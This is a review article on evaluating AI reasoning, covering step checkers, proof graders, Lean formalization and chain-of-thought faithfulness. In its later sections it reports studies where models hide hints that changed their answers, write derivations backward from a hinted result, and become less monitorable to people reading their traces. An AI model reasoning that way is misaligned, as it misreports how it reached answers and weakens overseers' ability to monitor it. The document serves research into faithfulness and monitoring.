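Most PRMs learn from maths problems, where a step is usually either right or wrong. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, cite evidence that leading PRMs generalize poorly to other subjects, particularly commonsense reasoning. To widen the training data, they generated nearly a million steps from planning puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. A program that knows the rules can grade each move:

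| Move | Label |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Will have to be undone | 0.5 |
| Legal but not the best | 0.75 |
| Part of a shortest solution | 1 |

Adding these labels to existing training sets improved PRMs on maths and other reasoning tests. The labels contain no human error, but most of the scale measures how useful a step is. Pushing a box into a corner, for example, is a legal move but gets 0.25 because it makes the puzzle unsolvable. Pisano and Navigli also left out puzzles with very long solutions, partly because they are disproportionately hard for PRMs to learn from, so the method does little for long traces.

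In medicine there is often no rulebook to check a step against. In *EvalQReason*, Freja, Catak and colleagues (2026) tested a method that doesn't need one. They averaged a model's word probabilities over each step and measured how much the averages changed from one step to the next. They then trained a classifier to predict from those changes whether the final answer was right. The best classifier ranked a right solution above a wrong one 97% of the time. On the medical exam questions, however, the measurements hardly differed between right and wrong solutions.

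Freja and colleagues conclude that models process the two kinds of reasoning in fundamentally different ways. The exam format could also explain the difference, since the medical questions were multiple choice and a model can guess the right option after poor reasoning. Either way, EvalQReason predicts whether an answer is right and does not judge whether any step is valid. Its medical result suggests that a signal that works in one subject may not work in another, but does not show how well a knowledgeable critic would check a diagnosis step by step.

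VisualProcessBench tests step checkers on problems with images. A solver may misread a 40° angle in a diagram as 60° and then reason flawlessly, so a checker that sees only the text can't detect the error. A checker that sees the image must read it correctly, and may fail on the same details as the solver. The BetaPRM results showed that better selection doesn't guarantee better checking on these problems either.

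An AI agent's trajectory, the sequence of actions it takes to complete a task, is closer to the long, untidy material that step checkers will increasingly face. In Agent Error Bench, a checker must find the earliest mistake in an agent's attempt at household tasks in a text world, online shopping or general research questions. GPT-4.1 found it in 28% of cases when simply prompted, and in 45% with a purpose-built debugging method. GPRM-14B reached 54% without training on agent tasks, which suggests that some of what it learned from maths carries over. It did best on the research questions (67%) and worst on the household tasks (46%). When it also had to identify which part of the agent was at fault, its average dropped to 39%.

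## Grading complete proofs: experts, model judges and proof assistants

As the functional equation showed, a proof can fail even when every line in it is correct. Suppose a solver claims that every square number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5. It checks the squares of numbers of the form 5k, 5k + 1 and 5k + 4, correctly gets remainders of 0, 1 and 1, and stops. The claim is false, because 2² = 4 leaves a remainder of 4. The same claim about division by 4 is true, but a proof that checks only 4k, 4k + 1 and 4k + 3 is still incomplete, because it never shows that the squares of numbers of the form 4k + 2 leave 0.

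*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly chosen research conjectures. It instructs its model judge to reject a proof that omits a necessary case, relies on a theorem whose conditions don't hold, or proves a weaker or different statement.

A judge can also be too strict. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model judge reported 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and two experts overruled it on three of them. The judge had compared those proofs with a longer human proof and marked them down for omitting a case that the statement did not require.

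### Expert graders

Expert graders usually work from a rubric that sets out what a proof must achieve to earn each score. The IMO scale runs from 0 to 7. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 0 to 1 for university-level proofs, with 0.25 for a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 for a complete argument with small gaps in the writing. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The graders gave full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference solution.

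Dekoninck and colleagues let the judges for the Open Proof Corpus abstain, and they marked fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. The 90.4% agreement mentioned earlier was measured only on the proofs that a second judge graded, about a tenth of the total.

The estimated error rate for each judge follows from that figure. Let p be the chance that a judge is wrong about a proof. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

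0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This rearranges to 2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0, which gives p = (1 − √0.808)/2, or about 5%. (The other solution, 95%, would mean that the judges were nearly always wrong.)

The calculation assumes that both judges have the same error rate and that their mistakes are independent. Their mistakes are not independent when a flaw is well hidden, since both judges are likely to miss it. Suppose both judges get the same 4% of proofs wrong and make independent mistakes on the rest. If they agree on 90.4% of all proofs, they must agree on 90% of the rest, which makes each judge's total error rate about 9%. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry because Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements came from one judge overlooking an error, not from unclear instructions.

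Partway through the project, the judges also began receiving lists of possible flaws written by OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict. They reported that the lists made them faster and more accurate. Their verdicts agreed with o4-mini's about as often as before, so the lists don't seem to have swayed them much.

Agreement is lower on research-level proofs. *IMProofBench* (2025) compared 144 pairs of gradings on 43 questions. The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the proof contained incorrect logic. Some graders were working outside their specialism, so specialists would probably agree more often.

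### Model judges on competition problems

A model judge receives the problem and the proof, often with a rubric or a reference solution. The evaluator may combine several verdicts by vote. Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 proofs, of which 36% were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have been 64% accurate. GPT-4.1 was 61.4% accurate. GPT-5 was 89.3% accurate with a single verdict and 90.8% with a majority vote of five.

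Dekoninck and colleagues describe GPT-5's judging as human-level because it agreed with human verdicts 90.8% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 90.4% of the time. If 5% of the human verdicts are wrong, even a perfect judge would score only 95%, and GPT-5's score implies that it is wrong about 5% of the time, like the human judges. This estimate again assumes independent mistakes. With 292 proofs, GPT-5's score also has a margin of error of about three points either way.

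Giving the judges reference solutions made little difference in this test. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points for GPT-5 and 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rose by 4.7 points for one of the weakest judges.

Most models judged their own proofs less accurately than those by other models. OpenAI's o3 gave the right verdict on 76.9% of its own proofs and on 85% to 88% of those by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own proofs, while Alibaba's Qwen3 was most accurate on its own. A model that overlooks a gap while writing a proof may well overlook it again when grading.

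Even so, o4-mini did better than chance at choosing among its own proofs. A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time. The figure rose to 36% when the model graded eight proofs separately and picked one, and to 47% when it compared them in pairs. Judging which of two proofs is better seems easier than judging whether either is correct.

Developers often describe a judge's quality by how closely its scores correlate with experts' scores. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares the average grades of 14 public models and reports correlations of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Across 170 of the developers' internal models, the correlation on advanced problems was 0.87. These correlations are weak evidence of how accurate the grade on any one proof is, because mistakes in both directions cancel in an average, and a judge that gave every model an extra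 point would still correlate perfectly. The paper recommends keeping human graders when individual grades matter.

### Disagreement at university level

QEDBench has 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Gonzalez and colleagues had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 proofs by five models, then gave the same proofs to seven model judges. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. The table shows the experts' overall result and the results of three of the model judges.

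| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others in their rows.)

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because it failed more of the sound proofs, which offset many of its false passes. It agreed with the experts on about 79% of proofs, compared with about 82% for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false-pass rate of the seven judges but still passed more than a third of the proofs the experts failed.

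The judges' leniency varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher on average than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 lower than the experts, probably because experts accept routine steps that a proof leaves out. Llama 4 Maverick and another lenient judge tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the effect was small.

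Changing the rubric barely affected how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched the experts'. The correlation was 0.69 under a general rubric and 0.67 under one that penalized using advanced theorems without proof. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model's own standard of rigour outweighs its instructions. The comparison is imperfect because the experts used only the general rubric. A judge that faithfully followed the stricter one would have diverged from their scores.

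They also found almost no tendency for judges to favour models from their own family. This is consistent with the Open Proof Corpus result, because a judge can grade its own proofs less accurately without grading them more leniently on average.

### Panels of cheap judges

If one judge is unreliable, an evaluator can use a panel of several. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested this on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems. Each judge saw a reference solution and scored the proof 0, 1, 6 or 7, with 6 and 7 counting as passes. The panel consisted of three inexpensive open models: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B.

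On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% of the time. A judge that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. The difference between the two models could be due to chance, but GPT-OSS-120B cost $0.32 and Opus cost $32.45.

Grayzel then ran the panel on all 1,000 proofs, 341 of which the human graders had passed.

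| Rule for passing a proof | Precision | Recall | False passes | False fails | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two judges pass it | 0.744 | 0.912 | 107 | 30 | 86.3% |
| All three judges pass it | 0.855 | 0.777 | 45 | 76 | 87.9% |

Precision is again the share of the panel's passes that were right, and recall is the share of proofs passed by the humans that the panel also passed. Requiring unanimity removed more than half of the false passes but more than doubled the false fails. This rule suits an evaluator who would rather reject a good proof than accept a bad one.

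Grayzel noticed the benefit of unanimity only while analysing the results, so he tested it on 600 proofs he had set aside, predicting that it would beat the other rules. It tied with them on agreement, but it had higher precision and lower recall than majority voting. The same difference in precision and recall appeared on a separate benchmark, where the ranking of the three individual judges reversed.

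A panel helps less if its members make the same mistakes. The three judges' individual precision and recall imply that they passed about 63, 120 and 183 of the 659 bad proofs. If their mistakes were independent, about 3 bad proofs would have passed all three judges, but 45 did. Human graders gave 32 of those 45 a grade of 4 or 5, which the judges could not give, so most of the shared mistakes involved proofs near the pass mark.

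### Why the studies disagree

The share of correct proofs in a test affects its headline figures. GPT-5.2 Pro on QEDBench and Grayzel's majority panel both rejected about 9% of correct proofs. The table shows how often each would agree with the human graders if its error rates stayed the same and 34% of the proofs were correct, as on IMO-GradingBench, or 68%, as on QEDBench.

| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | Agreement, 34% sound | Agreement, 68% sound |
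|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38% | 72% | 82% |
| Majority panel | 16% | 86% | 89% |

The mix of correct and flawed proofs has an even larger effect on precision. On their own benchmarks, about 17% of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed were flawed, compared with about 26% of those the panel passed. The panel's rate was higher because its benchmark had twice as many flawed proofs, even though the panel was much better at rejecting them.

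The mix doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 Pro passed so many more flawed proofs. University mathematics may be harder to check, and its conventions about what a writer can omit vary by subject. Strictness also matters, because QEDBench fails a proof that scores 0.75. Gonzalez and colleagues describe many proofs at that level as plausible but with a few subtle, fatal gaps, and judges find these harder to reject than obvious nonsense. The reference solutions in Grayzel's test may also have helped. He cites a study in which judges had no reference solutions, and cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than leading ones. But references barely helped in the Open Proof Corpus. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

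### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof without relying on a grader's opinion. A person or a model writes the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program checks that every inference follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. If the proof misses a case, Lean reports it as incomplete.

The writer of a formal proof can bypass the proof assistant's check by using the command "sorry", which accepts a claim without proof, or by adding a convenient axiom. Both are easy to search for. When OpenAI released formal proofs of ten results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that they contained no "sorry".

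It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For the earlier functional equation, the intended conclusion is "there is a number k such that f(x) = kx for every x". Someone might instead formalize "for every x there is a number k such that f(x) = kx", which is almost trivial because k can depend on x. If x isn't 0, k can be f(x)/x. If x is 0, any k works because f(0) = 0, as the first step of the earlier proof showed. Lean would correctly accept this short proof, but the original problem would remain unsolved.

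Experienced people make such mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers formalized 50 theorems from a leading journal by hand and reviewed the results. AI models then audited the formal statements and found mistakes in 11 of them. In another seven cases, the original journal article had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The dataset paper also reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

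Writing the formal proof used to be a bigger obstacle. In the 2025 Open Proof Corpus study, the best specialized Lean model solved under 19% of a set of university competition problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of a subset of them in ordinary language. By October 2026, one system had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems.

Formalization also reduces how much people have to read. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites work by Kallel and El Louadi on another set of AI-written results, where the statements people had to check were a small fraction of the full formal proofs.

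But a sound formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is sound. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

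### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results have Lean formalizations. If each family has one main result, somebody still has to read the argument to check more than 200 of them.

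OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

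Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and considered seven of them relevant, and only one was formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without Lean verification. Finding a qualified reader can also be difficult. One mathematician reported that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

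Model judges could take on some of this reading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a system called OSVerify reviewed eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems and found a significant mistake in every one. It also reports that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions survived revision. These preprints may or may not overlap with the October release. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) adds that OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes. These are selected successes, and they don't show how often OSVerify misses an error or raises a false alarm.

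They do show that a series of favourable AI reviews may be weak evidence that a proof is correct. The Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, had been open for more than 55 years. An early draft of an AI-assisted proof of it passed twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra before OSVerify found an error. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only about once in 4,000 times. OSVerify was running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, so it probably succeeded more because of its method of checking than because of a stronger model.

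## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

A step checker or a proof grader can judge whether a trace is valid, but not whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Its trace calculates the third side as √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Each step is correct, but the model may have reached 30 cm another way.

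| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The model calculates 13 with Pythagoras' theorem, adds the sides and gets 30 | The model remembers that this triangle's perimeter is 30, then writes out the same calculation |
| Invalid | The model takes the third side to be 5 + 12 = 17 and gets 34 | The prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model copies 32 but presents it as its own sum |

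The two valid traces could be identical word for word, even though one model calculated the answer and the other remembered it. The difference matters when the sides are 4 and 7, because the model that calculated can do it again, while the one that remembered may not get the answer. Faithfulness matters when an evaluator treats the trace as evidence of how the model works. It hardly matters to a grader who only wants to know whether a proof is correct, since how the model found the proof doesn't affect whether it is sound.

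The false hint in the table comes from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which sets four conditions for a faithful trace. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasons, the trace must include every critical factor, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is close to validity, and Barez and colleagues concede that it isn't strictly necessary, because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

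### Planting a hint

The commonest test gives the model a reason for its answer that the evaluator already knows about:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The share that do is the disclosure rate.

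In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased the prompts they gave to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 in two ways. Either the user suggested an answer, or the prompt included worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

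Some of those explanations contained no obvious error. In one example, Claude had to say whether a walker who follows a list of instructions returns to the starting point. It tracked the position correctly both with and without the bias, but it answered yes without the bias and no with it, on the grounds that the walker ended up facing a different way.

Turpin and colleagues also tested for social bias by swapping details between two people in a story. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to say whether a Black man or a White woman was trying to buy drugs. When the man asked about prices and the woman fidgeted with her pockets, the model chose the man and cited his question about prices. When the researchers swapped these details, it chose him again and cited his fidgeting. Each explanation looks plausible alone, but together they show that the cited evidence did not decide the answer.

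Anthropic ran a larger hint test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint adapted from Anthropic's. Disclosure rates, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little relation to the number of parameters a model used. A second grading method searched the traces for keywords and sent only those without a match to a panel of three model judges. The table covers the five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt.

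| Hint | Disclosure, Sonnet judge | Disclosure, keywords then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint ranked second lowest under one grader and highest under the other. The keyword search accepted any trace that mentioned the professor, while Young's judge had to decide whether the trace relied on the professor's opinion. The model rankings also changed, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B placing seventh of the 12 models under one method and first under the other.

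DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate has varied just as widely. It was 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in a study by Chua and Evans (cited by Barez and colleagues), and 75% or 95% in Young's, depending on the grader. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the model may have changed between the two studies. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A disclosure rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and grader the study used.

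Some switches may not be caused by the hint's content, since any change to a prompt can change a borderline answer. Young's sixth hint only moved the target answer to the first position, and it produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If chance alone caused that many switches for every hint, it would account for 29% of the 650 switches after "you gave this answer before", but only 6% of the 3,232 after the unauthorized answer key. The low disclosure rate for the "you gave this answer before" hint may therefore be partly noise.

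A trace that mentions the hint includes one factor that affected the answer, but its other steps may have had no effect. A trace that omits the hint is incomplete, but Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers go too far when they call it unfaithful. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments in favour of option B, write them down and then choose B because of them. The trace would leave out what prompted the search but still contain the reasoning that led to the answer.

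They tested this on three small models that failed to disclose the hint in at least 80% of cases. When they replaced the traces that didn't mention the hint with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% in one. By this second test, those traces had affected the answer. A further analysis separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace, and found that hints can influence the answer through traces that never mention them.

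Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and used the pass@k formula to calculate the chance that at least one of k traces would disclose the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, that chance was close to 90% at k = 16 with the professor hint. They take this as a sign that the single trace was too brief. But if each trace independently had a 13% chance of disclosing the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time, and a reader who sees one trace would still find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. More samples barely helped with hints in metadata or visual marks, and the length of the traces that didn't disclose the hint in Anthropic's study also counts against brevity as a general explanation.

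### Editing the trace

A second group of tests changes the trace and checks whether the answer changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this in four ways with a large Anthropic model:

- They cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning of the trace and let the model continue.
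- They replaced the trace with rows of dots.

One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of the population own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model clearly used the new figure, since it went on to calculate 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

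On other tasks, the trace hardly affected the answer. The last column below is roughly the average share of shortened traces that led to a different answer than the full trace did.

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Answers changed by cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic exam questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
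| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

In these five tasks, the better the model did without a trace, the less it relied on one. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can rely on a trace without benefiting much from it.

The dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computing time was not what made traces useful. Rewording the traces did not lower accuracy either, so the useful information was probably not hidden in the choice of words. Larger models depended on their traces less. On seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did.

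Later experiments found more traces that could be altered without much effect. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had little causal effect on answers to maths questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. In a 2024 study, dots worked in place of a readable trace, which they had not done for Lanham and colleagues, so the result evidently depends on the model and the task.

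If editing the written reasoning changes the answer, the model was using that reasoning, though the text may still omit other influences. Barez and colleagues warn that the edit may also have made the text so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaved erratically. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, but it may also have detected the inserted mistake, as a good solver should, or reached the same answer another way after the edit blocked its first route.

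*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) removes some of this ambiguity by changing one intermediate value and using a program to compute what the answer should then be. For the triangle, changing the third side from 13 to 15 should change the perimeter from 30 to 32. Any other new answer suggests confusion. An edit that preserves the meaning serves as a placebo and should leave the answer at 30.

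The paper also scores every trace, including those with wrong answers. The usual practice is to keep only traces that end in a right answer, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does to separate poor reasoning from plain failure. The choice can change the score. If a model follows the edited value on 45 of the 60 problems it originally got right and on 10 of the 40 it got wrong, it scores 75% when only the right answers are kept and 55% when every trace is counted.

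Editing tests and disclosure tests can also give opposite results for the same trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasoning into traces and reliably changed the answers. The models rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning when explaining their answers, and almost never did when it was blatantly out of place.

### Looking inside the model

Neither kind of test measures the model's computation directly. Lanham and colleagues call this their main limitation, because they had no independent record of the model's reasoning to compare with the trace. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for such a record.

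Barez and colleagues describe two cases from work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60", alongside features that did the addition. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In the second, a trigonometry question included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that seemed to arrive at 4, but its internal activity showed that it had started from 4 and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there.

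The second case is stronger evidence against traces because the trigonometry derivation came before the answer and looked like a calculation. The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer, so it shows that the model described its method wrongly but is weaker evidence about traces written before the answer.

To test whether an internal state matters, researchers remove it or replace it with the state from another run. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses replacements that each imply a particular new answer. If the model gives that answer, the state carried the content of the step. A drop in accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because damaging almost any part of a network can cause one. The study also runs an ordinary editing test on the same items to measure how much the two methods disagree.

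*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) looked for internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it wrote a trace first. Removing these shared features had a similarly large effect in both settings, while features active only with a trace added nothing further. On the tasks tested, the trace may have mostly restated a computation the model could do without it.

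If an internal state matches a written step and removing that state changes the answer, this is the most direct evidence that the step helped produce the answer, though it doesn't rule out other influences. A negative result may only mean that the researchers examined the wrong components, because a model spreads its computation over many of them and another pathway can take over when one fails. Detailed methods also require a lot of computation on large models, and most examine one token at a time, although a reasoning step may be several sentences long.

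### Are traces worth grading as reasoning?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, does many things in parallel, and a single line of prose can describe at most one of them. They add that many researchers ignore the problem. Of 1,000 recent papers about traces, 21.7% built methods or safety arguments that would fail if the traces were unfaithful, and among medical papers the share was 14 of 35. (GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate.)

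Kambhampati goes further and suspects that a trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory, bringing the model closer to useful material in its training data whether or not the words make sense. If he is right, high marks from a step checker don't show that the model reached its answer through those steps. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the company's models reason as a human would, and that some well-known negative results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Much of the evidence against traces does come from small or old models, though outsiders can't easily repeat the tests on the newest ones.

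The best argument for grading traces is that models rely on them more when problems are harder. A model that can add two numbers without writing anything down may have to store partial sums when adding sixteen, and the trace is the obvious place to do it. Lanham and colleagues found this pattern in addition problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise reports that difficulty determines how much a trace affects the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), however, found that the model's family mattered more than difficulty, and that whatever a model wrote after settling on an answer had little effect.

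Before grading the steps, an evaluator can test whether the answers depend on the written reasoning. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of problems when it writes out its reasoning and 10% when it doesn't. At least eight-ninths of its correct answers then depend on writing something down. If accuracy stays low when the model writes dots instead of reasoning, the content matters too, and errors in the steps are probably errors in the model's reasoning. If the model scores 90% with or without written reasoning, a grade for the steps measures how well it writes explanations.

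Even when a model needs its trace to reach the answer, the trace may leave things out, such as a hint that suggested the approach. Nwadike and colleagues accept that traces are imperfect and recommend that evaluators measure faithfulness and report it alongside validity. Barez and colleagues recommend much the same, despite the contrast between the two papers' titles, and also want developers to keep using traces for monitoring.

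### Monitoring, and traces that outsiders can't see

Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's trace can detect behaviour they care about, such as cheating on a test. It requires less than faithfulness, because a trace could misdescribe most of a calculation and still reveal a plan to look up the answer. But a trace could also describe the calculation accurately and omit the one fact the reader needed.

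OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed report, which calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI says that the evidence so far comes largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in its other evaluations. The company still concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the trace. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called monitoring the trace valuable but "fragile".

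Future model designs could also weaken the argument from difficulty, because a model that can do more work internally has less need to write its steps down. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing any text. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque. Nwadike and colleagues argue that internal loops usually run for a limited number of rounds, so they would not fully replace a written trace.

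Outside evaluators often never see the trace. Quanta reports that OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. When OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026, Bubeck said the company had released the chain of thought. But the published document was a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with help from another OpenAI model.

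A summary can differ from the trace in the places a grader checks. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the third side of a triangle as 16 and later uses 13 without comment. A summarizer might well drop the 16, and a step checker would then pass the solution despite the error in the trace. A summary can also add an error or omit a justification, and the model would then lose marks for something it got right. Editing the summary doesn't test faithfulness, because the model never used the summary to reach its answer.

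Young's results suggest that final answers can leave out much of what the traces disclose. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, although a model asked to select one option may just have given a short answer. Either way, an evaluator who saw only the final answers would have recorded GPT-OSS-120B as never disclosing a hint, while Young's judge, reading the traces, ranked it second of the 12 models.

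## Testing whether a model questions the problem it is given

Every test described so far gives the model a problem that is supposed to have an answer. The simplest form of inquiry-based assessment uses a flawed problem instead. The evaluator removes a fact the solver needs, adds one that contradicts the rest, or asks for a proof of something false. The model may object, ask for the missing fact, decline to answer (abstain) or answer anyway.

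Suppose a tank holds 120 litres of water and a pump removes 8 litres a minute. The pump empties the tank in 120/8 = 15 minutes. The table shows three ways to make this problem faulty.

| Damage | New wording | A good reply | Answering anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The pump removes water "at a steady rate" | Asks for the rate | Assumes 10 litres a minute and gives 12 minutes |
| Contradiction | "After 5 minutes, 100 litres remain" | Points out that 8 litres a minute would leave 80 | Ignores the new fact and gives 15 minutes |
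| False claim | "Show that the pump takes 12 minutes" | Shows that it takes 15 | Produces a faulty proof of 12 |

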